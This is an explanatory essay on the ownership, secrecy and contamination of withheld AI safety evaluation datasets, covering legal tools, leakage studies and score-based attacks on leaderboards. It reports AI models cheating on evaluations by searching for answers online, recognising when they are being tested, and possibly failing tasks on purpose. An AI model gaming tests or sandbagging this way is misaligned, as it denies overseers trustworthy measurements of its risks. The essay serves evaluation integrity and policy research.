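# Who Should Own and Control Withheld Safety Evaluation Datasets

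## What is a withheld safety evaluation dataset, and what does controlling one involve?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful, such as giving working advice on growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a computer network. Most of these tests use a stored collection of questions or tasks. Many people who build these collections publish them so that anyone can run the test. A withheld safety evaluation dataset is instead one that someone deliberately keeps from the public, from the developers whose models are tested, or from both.

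Holders usually withhold a dataset for one of two reasons. The first is that if a developer (the company or group that builds the model) has seen the questions, it can train the model on them, and the score is then a poor measure of how the model handles unfamiliar material. The second is that the contents can be dangerous. For example, a sufficiently detailed question about a pathogen, with its answer, gives some help to someone who wants to make one.

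Someone has to store a secret dataset, decide who may see it, and take responsibility for the scores. People tend to call that party the owner, but legal title, possession of a copy, and authority over the results may belong to different parties.

### How a test runs

An item is one question, prompt or task, together with its answer or scoring rule. In Inspect, open-source testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a test consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is typically a table with one column for the input, which is the text the model receives, and one for the target, which is the ideal answer or grading guidance. The solver produces an answer to each input, and can be a single call to the model or an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools over many turns. The scorer then evaluates the answers, often by comparing them with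 the targets.

Scoring is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for open-ended ones. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes using a second model to grade open-ended answers against a rubric written by domain experts, and checking its grades against scores from human experts. For hacking tasks, the institute hides a "flag" in a target computer system and counts the attempt as a success if the model being tested finds it.

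Who can see the test items depends on where the model runs. The person or body running the test, called the evaluator, usually reaches a commercial model through an API, an interface that sends text to the developer's servers and returns a reply. The evaluator can keep the answer key private but must send each question in full, and the developer's server can log every word. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with school exams, where candidates remember little of the paper and seldom spread it widely. Some evaluators therefore ask for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that they can run it on their own machines. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), many evaluators do receive weights for certain high-stakes tests, but developers have their own secrets to protect and do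 not give weights to everyone.

Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items, or close variants of them, before or during the test. It can happen when a developer deliberately trains on the test, when server logs end up in training data, or when ordinary web collection picks up test items. Outsiders have trouble ruling it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training data often amounts to a considerable share of the internet and that commercial developers often do not specify their sources. The standard precaution is a held-out set, whose items are kept out of training so that scores reflect performance on unseen material.

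Some safety evaluations cannot be reduced to a dataset. UK AISI also has experts probe a model freely, and it runs studies of whether people perform a task better with the model than with an internet search. Much of the probing depends on what the experts know. But evaluators can save the experts' prompts for reuse as a red-team dataset, a collection of prompts written to draw harmful behaviour from a model. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on evaluation, notes that evaluators can automate some red-team testing, and gives refusal testing as its example.

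### What a model can do and what it does

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as capable of X, roughly, if it would usually succeed at X when it tried. A capable model may still decline to try. For example, it may be able to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refuse to do so.

A capability test measures what a model can do, for instance with difficult questions in hazardous biology. A behaviour test measures what the model does, for instance whether it refuses a harmful request. (Much of the literature calls this "propensity".) A score on one is a poor guide to the other. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure.

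Researchers differ on how to separate capability tests from behaviour tests. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) classifies jailbreak-style prompts, which are worded to get past a model's refusals, as capability evaluation because they show whether the model will help with a harmful task. Under the definitions used here, a refusal test is a behaviour test, however the prompt is worded.

The distinction matters for secrecy because knowing the test items in advance biases the two scores in different directions. A model that has memorised the answers to a hazardous-biology test looks more dangerous than it is, while one that has learned to refuse a known list of harmful prompts looks safer than it is. A developer with a product to launch will mind the second error much less. Capability tests can also make a model look safer than it is. UK AISI mentions the concern that AI systems might in future be manipulated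 to fail particular tasks, and knowing the items would presumably make that easier.

### Private, gated and public release

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) sorts test sets into four levels of access: fully public, public without the answers, private but open to researchers, and closed. It adds a fifth class for sets that change continually. For most purposes, three broad forms are enough.

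Some evaluation datasets are public. Stanford University, for example, publishes the prompts, model outputs and scoring for its HELM test suite, so anyone can rerun the tests and any developer can train on them.

The holder of a *gated* dataset releases the items only to applicants who pass vetting or accept conditions. Applicants for WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts from the Allen Institute for AI, must fill out a form on the data-sharing site Hugging Face and accept the institute's guidelines on responsible use. A stricter gate would check who applicants are and why they want the material.

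Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, uses private datasets to rank models on its SEAL leaderboards. According to Truong and colleagues, the public can see the broad task categories but not the specifics.

HELM and SEAL are mostly general tests rather than dedicated safety sets, but safety sets can be released in the same ways. Many tests also combine forms of release, with a public portion that developers can experiment on and a private portion used for official scores.

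A holder can also publish one layer of a test and withhold another. Truong and colleagues separate test content from test design. Content is the items, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the method of adding up the scores. Design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The sponsor of the SAT, the American college admissions test, keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST has long taken a similar approach to face recognition software. It tests vendors' algorithms on unseen images, often keeps the images secret afterwards, and publishes the results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency has since launched a programme that tests AI models on blind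 data, starting with systems that handle both images and text.

### The powers inside "ownership"

Suppose a charity pays a university laboratory to write 600 questions that test whether models can troubleshoot dangerous laboratory work. The grant agreement gives the charity legal ownership of the dataset and the sole right to release it. The laboratory keeps the right to correct questions. A government institute stores the only complete copy and runs the test. A developer lets the institute test an unreleased model, on condition that no results are published without the developer's consent.

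| Power | What its holder can do | Who has it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | License or sell the set, and sue over copying | The charity |
| Custody | Store the items and control physical access | The institute |
| Reading the items | See questions and answers | The laboratory and the institute |
| Running the test | Send items to a model and score the replies | The institute |
| Publishing results | Decide whether and when scores appear | The developer, through its veto |
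| Correcting or retiring items | Fix a faulty answer or drop an exposed question | The laboratory |
| Releasing the set | Open the items to outsiders or to everyone | The charity |

The institute is the custodian, which means it physically holds the items and controls their use but does not own them. Suppose its staff notice that the model's answer to question 212 is better than the one in the answer key. They cannot change the key. The laboratory can, but it cannot see the model's replies because the testing agreement makes them confidential. The charity owns question 212 but has never read it. The developer has no rights in the dataset, but it alone can stop the public from learning the score.

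One organization can own a test that another runs. OpenAI, for example, owns most of the questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that the research group Epoch AI built and runs. An arrangement that names only an owner therefore doesn't settle most of the rows in the table. The last row needs more care than the others because publication can't be undone, whereas a custodian can withdraw permission to read or run a test.

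### What copyright, trade secrets and contracts can do

A holder has three main legal tools, each with a gap in its protection. The details here are for US law; the European Union also gives database makers a separate right.

Copyright protects the wording of an original item from the moment a person writes it. The owner must register the work before suing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) explains. Registration ordinarily requires depositing a copy, which is a problem if the item must stay secret. The U.S. Copyright Office's *§ 202.13 Secure tests* allows an alternative for confidential examinations. The applicant uploads a redacted version and shows officials the full text under secure conditions, and the Office keeps only the redacted version. The rule treats each question, with its answers and any accompanying passage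 or diagram, as one work.

It is doubtful how far AI tests can use this route. The rule defines a secure test as one given under supervision, at specified centres and on scheduled dates, with an exception for online versions of exams that normally ran at such centres before May 2020. Sending prompts to a server does not obviously fit this definition. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 64*, a bank of questions is not itself a secure test, but the Office will register individual items as a group if they meet its conditions, including that they are for use in a secure test. Some items may have no copyright to register. US law requires a human author, so questions that a model generates without creative human control are probably free for anyone to copy.

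A developer may still be able to train on a validly copyrighted test if the training is fair use, a defence under which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* also held that downloading pirated books into a permanent library was not fair use, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* suggested that market harm could defeat the defence in other cases.

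A federal appeals court reached the opposite result in September 2026, on different facts. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that a start-up had infringed copyright by using Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. The court stressed that the start-up set out to compete directly with Westlaw for a highly similar purpose, and that its system did not generate new text. A Manhattan court is considering the same question about chatbots in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the judge accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6 and had not yet ruled.

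None of these disputes concerned a test set, and either side could cite them. A developer that trains on a safety test is not selling a rival test, so the Westlaw ruling helps the test's owner less than it first appears. But training on a test can destroy its value to buyers, and an owner who sells evaluations might persuade a court that this counts as market harm. In any case, copyright protects expression, not ideas, so a developer can write new questions on the same points and train on those.

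Trade secret law comes closer to what the holder of a private test wants. It protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It covers the substance of an answer key as well as the wording. The holder can sue someone who obtains the secret by improper means or uses it in breach of a duty. The protection does not stop a developer from arriving at the same questions independently, and it generally ends once the items are public. An evaluator that sends its items to a developer's server without confidentiality terms weakens its case that it took reasonable steps.

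Contracts can fill some of these gaps. A testing agreement can forbid a developer from training on the items, however courts rule on fair use, and from recording them. UK AISI cites such non-logging guarantees as one way evaluators can protect the integrity of their tests. Licence terms can impose similar restrictions on users of gated and public sets. But a contract binds only the parties to it. A researcher who reposts prompts from a gated set breaches the terms they accepted, but those terms don't bind a company whose software later collects the repost.

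*Double Blind Evals* warns that private items could leak by accident into later training runs even if the developer has signed a contract and switched off logging, so good faith alone does not fully protect them. The holder might never find out. If it did, it could seek damages, but someone would still have to retire the exposed questions. In the invented case above, the university laboratory has that power, but it is not a party to the testing agreement and has no right to be told about the leak.

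## How far does publishing a test spoil it?

A published test can end up in a model's training data without a breach of contract, and often without anyone intending it. How much this distorts the score depends on how often the items appear there and what the model learns afterwards. Some published tests have become nearly useless for comparing leading models, while on others the effect is hard to detect.

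### How public items reach a model

Published tests most often reach a model through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, much of it from the web. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, checked how often this happened to MATH-500, a widely used selection of 500 competition problems from a larger public test called MATH. Anand took a 15-word run from the middle of each of the 346 problems that were long enough and searched for it in the full training text of OLMo 2, an open model. Anand found matches for 183 problems, or 53%. Only about 8% of the problems appeared in a large collection of general web text. Most of the exposure therefore came from specialised mathematical material, so a developer can pick up the test unintentionally while looking for good mathematics to train on.

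Later training data can also contain reworded test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2, for "semantic duplicates", which have the same content as a test question in different words. Standard filters miss these because they look for matching strings. Further training on such duplicates raised scores even on questions from the same test that the researchers had held back, but not on related tests. At realistic rates of contamination, the duplicates could raise scores on the held-back questions about as much as exact copies did, or more. Training on items that resembled the test questions but did not duplicate them brought no such gain.

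A developer can also train on the test deliberately. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) matched GPT-4's score after training on reworded test items. Finally, a model with web access can look up the answers while it takes the test.

A test can be spoiled even if it is never published. Angulo and colleagues describe a private genetics test written from published case reports. Nobody leaks the questions, but the model was trained on the reports and can reproduce the answers.

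### What repeated copies do to a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of exposure by training models from scratch on web text mixed with a known number of copies of a test. They used 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each number of copies at each of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and then had the models solve the problems.

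With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of the clean models, which could solve almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

A hundred copies of the test set made up an unusually large share of the training text, roughly 2% for the largest model. That model was trained on about 7 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and the test set is about 1.4 million tokens long. Leading commercial models are trained on trillions of tokens, and even a much-copied test is a tiny fraction of that.

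The gains came from memorising the text. When the researchers changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, scores fell to the level of clean models at every dose. This seems to conflict with the findings of Spiesberger and colleagues, who saw gains spread to held-out questions. The most likely explanation is that Schaeffer and colleagues' models were too small to do mathematics at all, so they had no skill for the extra practice to improve.

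Smaller doses did show up in a more sensitive measure, the loss, which is lower when a model better predicts the text of the reference solutions. For each number of copies R, the researchers fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computing power spent on training and E is the loss that would remain however much anyone spent. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Even one copy gave almost every model a lower loss than the clean models' E, a level they could approach only with unlimited computing power. That comparison assumes the curve holds far beyond the models that the researchers trained. It also concerns prediction rather than success: a model that had read one copy still could not solve the problems.

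Later training can weaken the effect. The researchers trained some models for up to 16 times longer on fresh text. This improved predictions of the test solutions for models with little contamination, but worsened them for heavily contaminated models because the new text diluted what they had memorised. The shift from helping to hurting came at 32 copies of the test for the 34-million-parameter models, but at a single copy for those with 93 million. Larger models gain more from seeing a test but also lose the advantage more readily. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems helped models that had read fewer than 10 copies and hurt those that had read more.

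Memorised answers were also less reliable when evaluators raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's replies less predictable. Increasing it from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low contamination and cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination. Scores fell most on long solutions, since one wrong token can disrupt a recitation. For the largest model with 316 copies in its training data, the same change cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

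These numbers are hard to extrapolate to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment is tiny by current standards, and MATH was the only test. Leading models can also solve many published problems without having memorized them, so memorization can raise their scores less.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks from an earlier test. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must write a fix, and the evaluator checks it with tests the model has not seen.

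In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many tasks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

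The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to test OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced either the original human fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Gemini produced one fix, including the line numbers of the change, from only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the official fixes while generating its prompts, so OpenAI used a second model to check that the prompts had not revealed too much.

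The two problems made each other worse. A model can pass a task that leaves out a requirement if it remembers the requirement from elsewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a detail from the project's release notes.

The audit gives much stronger evidence that models had seen the test material than that this raised their scores, because OpenAI did not estimate how many points memory had added to any score. The models could also have learned many of the fixes from the projects' code and release notes, which were public before the test existed. Keeping the list of 500 tasks secret would not have prevented that. OpenAI also had a stake in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that a contaminated test can make a company's rivals look better than they are.

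OpenAI initially recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation, this time citing faulty tasks rather than leakage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. By then, leading models' pass rate on the public part of the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

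### Looking up the answers during the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that a model with a search tool can find test questions and their answers during the test. The usual precaution of testing a model on questions written after its training ended does not prevent this.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem on six medical tests, mostly using Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning outsiders can read in full. In one run, the agent was partway through a diagnosis when it found the answer on the study-help site Chegg. It dropped its own reasoning and gave that answer.

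How often this happened varied widely between tests. On MedMCQA, an older test that many websites have copied, the agent found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its working answer was right 19% of the time just before it found the answer and 79% just after. The agent found answers much less often on most of the newer tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that finding answers inflated overall scores by up to 4%.

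An agent can also find answers online that it did not need. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it.

The same thing happens on safety tests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, reviewed old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, at least 0.3% of the logs showed a model succeeding because it had found the solution online. CAISI counted three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. These numbers are small, but the models are now old. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat on some hacking tasks, and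 that searching the internet for solutions was a common method. The institute's staff read transcripts by hand to keep successes achieved by cheating out of its published scores.

### Why the direction of the error matters

When leaked answers inflate the score on a capability test, the result is usually a false alarm. A developer might delay a release or add safeguards unnecessarily, which is expensive, and repeated false alarms could lead officials to ignore a real one. But the immediate mistake is on the side of caution. A low score is still useful after publication, because a model that fails even though it may have seen the answers is probably weak in the subject, unless it is failing on purpose. The alarm can be real if the answer key contains hazardous detail, since a model that has memorised the key may be able to repeat it to a user.

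Training a model on a behaviour test's published prompts makes it look safer than it is, and people may then release it with fewer protections. Contamination is therefore a stronger reason to withhold behaviour tests than to withhold tests of dangerous capabilities. The better reason to withhold capability tests is often what they contain.

There are few direct measurements of how much publishing a behaviour test spoils it, and they are weak. The closest evidence concerns guard models, which are separate programs that screen prompts before a chatbot answers them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared several guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones, and Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from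 64.8% to 24.1%. However, the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harmful request in an innocent-looking context. Harder prompts would lower scores even for a guard model that had never seen either set.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a starker case. A classifier called protectai-v2 had a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, and zero on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors. Here too, the two tests may contain different kinds of prompts. A score of zero means that the classifier correctly flagged none of the harmful prompts, as one would expect if its makers had built it to catch something else. JBB-Behaviors is also the prompt set of JailbreakBench, which served as familiar public material in the previous comparison but as unseen material in this one.

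A better experiment would compare an ordinary chat model's refusals on published prompts with its refusals on new prompts of the same style and difficulty. Neither study did this. It is reasonable to worry that publication makes models look safer than they are, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the size of any such effect.

### Learning to recognise a test

Publishing a behaviour test might also spoil it without giving away any answers. A model trained on many tests, and many papers about them, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with an ordinary user.

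*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families and found signs that models can recognize when they are being tested. This awareness depended mainly on instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, rather than on the model's size. The study does not show that published tests cause it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified provides a suggestive example, in which GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model may have learned this from public descriptions of the test or worked it out from its instructions. If published tests contribute to this awareness, withholding the items would help only partly, because new items in a familiar format can still look like a test.

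### What publication is good for

Developers can use red-team prompts to train a model to resist known attacks, as well as to score it. This protection is real even when the score exaggerates it, because people who want to misuse a model can copy prompts from the same public collections. The Allen Institute made WildJailbreak largely for such training. Small developers probably benefit most, since few of them can pay for their own red team.

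One compromise is to publish half of a collection for training and keep the other half for scoring, but scores on the private half may overstate how safe a model is. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on disguised versions of some of a test's questions also raised scores on the held-back questions, but not on related tests. If refusals work the same way, a model trained on the public half would do well on the private half and might still fail against attacks of a different design. Prompts written independently by other people would be a better check.

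### Detectors and canary strings

Current methods for detecting whether a model has seen a test are not good enough to let evaluators publish freely and throw out the spoiled scores. A popular one gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it can write the rest word for word. Anand tried this on seven open models with 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics contest that none of the models could have seen. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models completed it exactly in 6.2% of cases. Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. There were no such false alarms when the models saw 60% or less.

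Missed contamination is the more serious fault. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of the problems exactly. Two models in Anand's audit, which DeepSeek made by further training Qwen2.5-Math models, could recite almost nothing that unrelated models couldn't also guess. They may have kept the benefit of seeing the problems but lost the exact words, though Anand does not regard this as proven. Anand also cites a finding that a brief round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can hide the signs that detectors rely on.

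If a model recites an answer it could not have guessed, that is good evidence it was exposed to the test, but finding no such answers is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Developers can check for exposure better than outsiders because they can search their own training data, though the usual filters miss reworded copies. Angulo and colleagues argue that a truthful report on a closed model must often list contamination as "unknown". They also note that a model can find answers online during a particular test run. Examining the model or its training data cannot rule this out, so an evaluator has to read the transcript of that run.

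An easier precaution is a canary string, a unique piece of marker text, usually a long random code, that test makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for test sets posted online.

The canary string works only on copies that still carry it. People who paste a question into a forum don't copy the string with it, and Wang and colleagues report that forums and exam-preparation sites often repost medical test questions. Developers choose whether to filter out marked text, and one who wants to train on the test can delete the string. The string also doesn't stop an agent from reading the page during a test. If a model can recite the string when evaluators ask, it has almost certainly been trained on some text containing it, though not necessarily on the test questions.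 A model that can't recite it may still have been trained on every question in an unmarked copy.

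## How long does keeping a test private protect it?

Keeping a test's questions private prevents most contamination at first. But each time an evaluator uses the test, the developer may gain a copy of the questions, a score, or a better idea of what the evaluator tends to ask.

### Why hiding a test can discourage gaming

If a developer knows the 200 prompts in a safety test, the easiest way to score well is to train the model to refuse those 200. A developer that doesn't know the prompts has more reason to make the model refuse harmful requests in general. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this kind of incentive, mostly without AI tests in mind, and Truong and colleagues apply two of these models' results.

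In 2020, Braverman and Garg studied people who can change how they appear to a classifier, at some cost, to get a better result. For example, an applicant might pay for coaching that raises a test score without making them a better student. They measured a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what people spend on such changes, and showed that the most efficient rule must include some randomness. In AI testing, a hidden set of questions that changes between runs adds randomness, because the same model can get different scores on different days. The score would no longer be random to a developer that knew the questions in advance.

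Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modelled an employer that rewards a worker on several measures of performance. The employer announces two possible sets of weights and says it will choose between them at random. The worker can't safely concentrate on one measure, so they spread their effort across the measures. Random weighting can beat any transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which tasks come easily to them. A safety evaluator could do something similar by announcing that it will test for both biological and cyber misuse without saying how much each will count.

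Developers know more than evaluators about which tasks their models do well. It is less obvious that a large company dislikes risk, though one that would have to delay a launch after a bad score probably does. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that openness can work better when it leads people to improve rather than to game the test. Braverman and Garg did not expect secrecy to last, since "some information is bound to leak over time".

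### Each run shows the developer the items

Running a test through an API sends the developer every question, so a private test is best protected against that developer on its first run. After that, the protection depends on the developer's promise not to keep or use the logs, and an evaluator that tests models from six companies relies on that promise from all six.

The developer still lacks the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model can often write one. For many behaviour tests the key hardly matters, because the right response to a harmful request is usually to refuse it.

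A holder can ration the questions. With a bank of 1,000, it could use a fresh 100 each time, which allows ten runs per developer before any question repeats, but each score is less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 5 points with 100. Halving the error uses up four times as many questions.

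Evaluators could avoid this exposure by running the model on their own machines or in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware meant to keep the test and the model secret from each other's owners. With either method, a developer could still learn from the scores or from the general character of the test.

### How scores give away answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how someone can exploit a test using only the scores. It was written with Kaggle in mind, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions where competitors receive the test questions without the answers, submit lists of predicted answers, and see how each list scores.

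Suppose a competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 lists of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions. Each list gets about 500 right, typically give or take 16 by luck. The competitor then reverses all the answers in every list that scored below half, so a list with 488 right becomes one with 512 right. The lists now average about 51.3% correct. Finally, the competitor answers each question by majority vote among the 100 lists.

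The small advantages add up in the vote, and the final list scores about 60%. On new questions the same method would score 50%, because the competitor has learned only about this particular answer key. (In Blum and Hardt's version the competitor discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here.)

For k submissions and n questions, with k much smaller than n, the expected score is roughly

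1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

The false gain therefore grows with the square root of the number of submissions divided by the number of questions, so doubling it takes about four times as many submissions. Using 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 would cut a gain of 10 points to about 3. Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack, which works as long as they are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions that is about 3 percentage points, so publishing only whole percentages would not stop it.

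*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) reports a related attack that used returned scores to reach a perfect score, and fourth place out of 848, in the first stage of a cervical cancer screening contest.

In principle, a developer could do the same to a private AI test without seeing the questions. It could submit programs that use a fixed formula to turn the letters of each question into a yes or a no, then combine them as above. More realistically, a developer would test many versions of a model and advertise the best result. If 100 versions were equally good and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 4 points above its true level on the 1,000-question test. Real versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

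### Publishing only clear improvements

The obvious defence is to limit the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt proposed an alternative, the Ladder, which lets competitors submit as often as they like. The organiser compares each submission with the same competitor's previous best. If the new submission is better by a set margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the competitor sees the old score.

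Most of the random lists in the example would then reveal almost nothing. Each success also raises the threshold for the next, so under this attack the number of successes grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

Blum and Hardt proved that, whatever strategy the competitor uses, the error in the Ladder's best published score is, with high probability, at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions loosens this guarantee by at most a quarter, whereas under ordinary scoring a hundredfold increase can multiply the error by ten. The proof counts the possible sequences of replies. If the margin is η, the published score can improve only about 1/η times, and every other reply repeats an earlier one. There are therefore relatively few sequences a competitor can receive,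 and a long enough test will accurately score every submission those sequences could prompt.

In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary leaderboard soon showed scores far above the true ones, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. Applying the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality hardly changed the rankings, so honest competitors would have lost little.

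The method suits safety tests less well because they are usually small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about a million items. By the same rule, 600 questions would guarantee only that the reported score is within about 12 percentage points of the true one. This is a worst case, and the paper found no efficient attack that causes so large an error. However, it notes that a competitor can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack that badly inflates Ladder scores when the test is small. A variant called LadderBoot held up better in its experiments.

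The Ladder also doesn't show a safety evaluator when a new version does worse. It tracks a competitor's best result, so the worse version gets the old score, even though it may be the one about to go on sale. The holder could give the true score only to a regulator, but the developer would then learn something about it from the regulator's decision.

### What happened on Kaggle

In practice, Kaggle competitors rarely inflated their scores this way. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle calculates the public score from one part of the test and picks the winner using another part, whose scores it reveals only at the end. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that competitors had fitted their models to the part used for the public score.

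Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. In most of the exceptions, the test set was very small or the organisers had not split it randomly into public and final parts. One test set had only 418 examples, half in each part. The researchers questioned whether the common practice of limiting reuse makes tests any more reliable.

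One possible reason, which Blum and Hardt had suggested, is that someone who uses the public score only to check whether a new attempt clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily. Kaggle's rules probably helped too, because the prize depends on the final part, and a competitor who fits the public part too closely is likely to lose. But a developer that advertises its score on a private safety test usually faces no second test.

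The Kaggle results are good evidence that ordinary repeated use does little harm to a large test. They are less reassuring when the test has a few hundred items and the developer has a commercial reason to raise its score.

### Learning the kind of question

A developer can also prepare for a private test without learning any of its items or answers. Suppose a hidden refusal test consists mostly of single requests in English about chemical weapons. A developer that works this out can train its model to refuse thousands of similar requests. The model may then pass the test while still complying with such requests in other languages or over long conversations. Spiesberger and colleagues saw similarly narrow gains in their experiments.

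*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows about some of the tasks that matter to the public, and the developer may know about others. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator then draws the tasks and publishes the score. If the evaluator doesn't know about every task that matters, no fixed, published list can guarantee the best result for the public, because the developer will train for the list.

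If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private list, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks the list might contain. An evaluator can thus encourage work on dangers it has never thought of, as long as the developer believes that it might test for them. The public's loss compared with the best possible model is at most

4B × TV

B is the most that the choice of model can change performance on any one task. TV measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from what matters to the public, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

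A score from a single task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to use several tasks per round, but this teaches the developer more about the evaluator's habits each time. For a developer whose beliefs start out correct, Truong and colleagues show that after t rounds of k tasks, drawn from N possible tasks, the public's loss is at most 4B × kt/(kt + N), where B is the most the public could lose. With 400 possible tasks and four per round, this limit is 36% of B after ten rounds. By round 34 it exceeds B, so it no longer guarantees anything. The actual loss may grow more slowly, since developers need time to act on what they learn.

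The researchers also simulated the game with 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, describing them in terms of eight underlying skills. At the start, the evaluator knew only tasks that used four of the skills. When the evaluator kept drawing from the same mix, the loss grew each round, and grew faster when it revealed more tasks. When the evaluator kept shifting the mix towards neglected skills, the loss rose at first and then fell.

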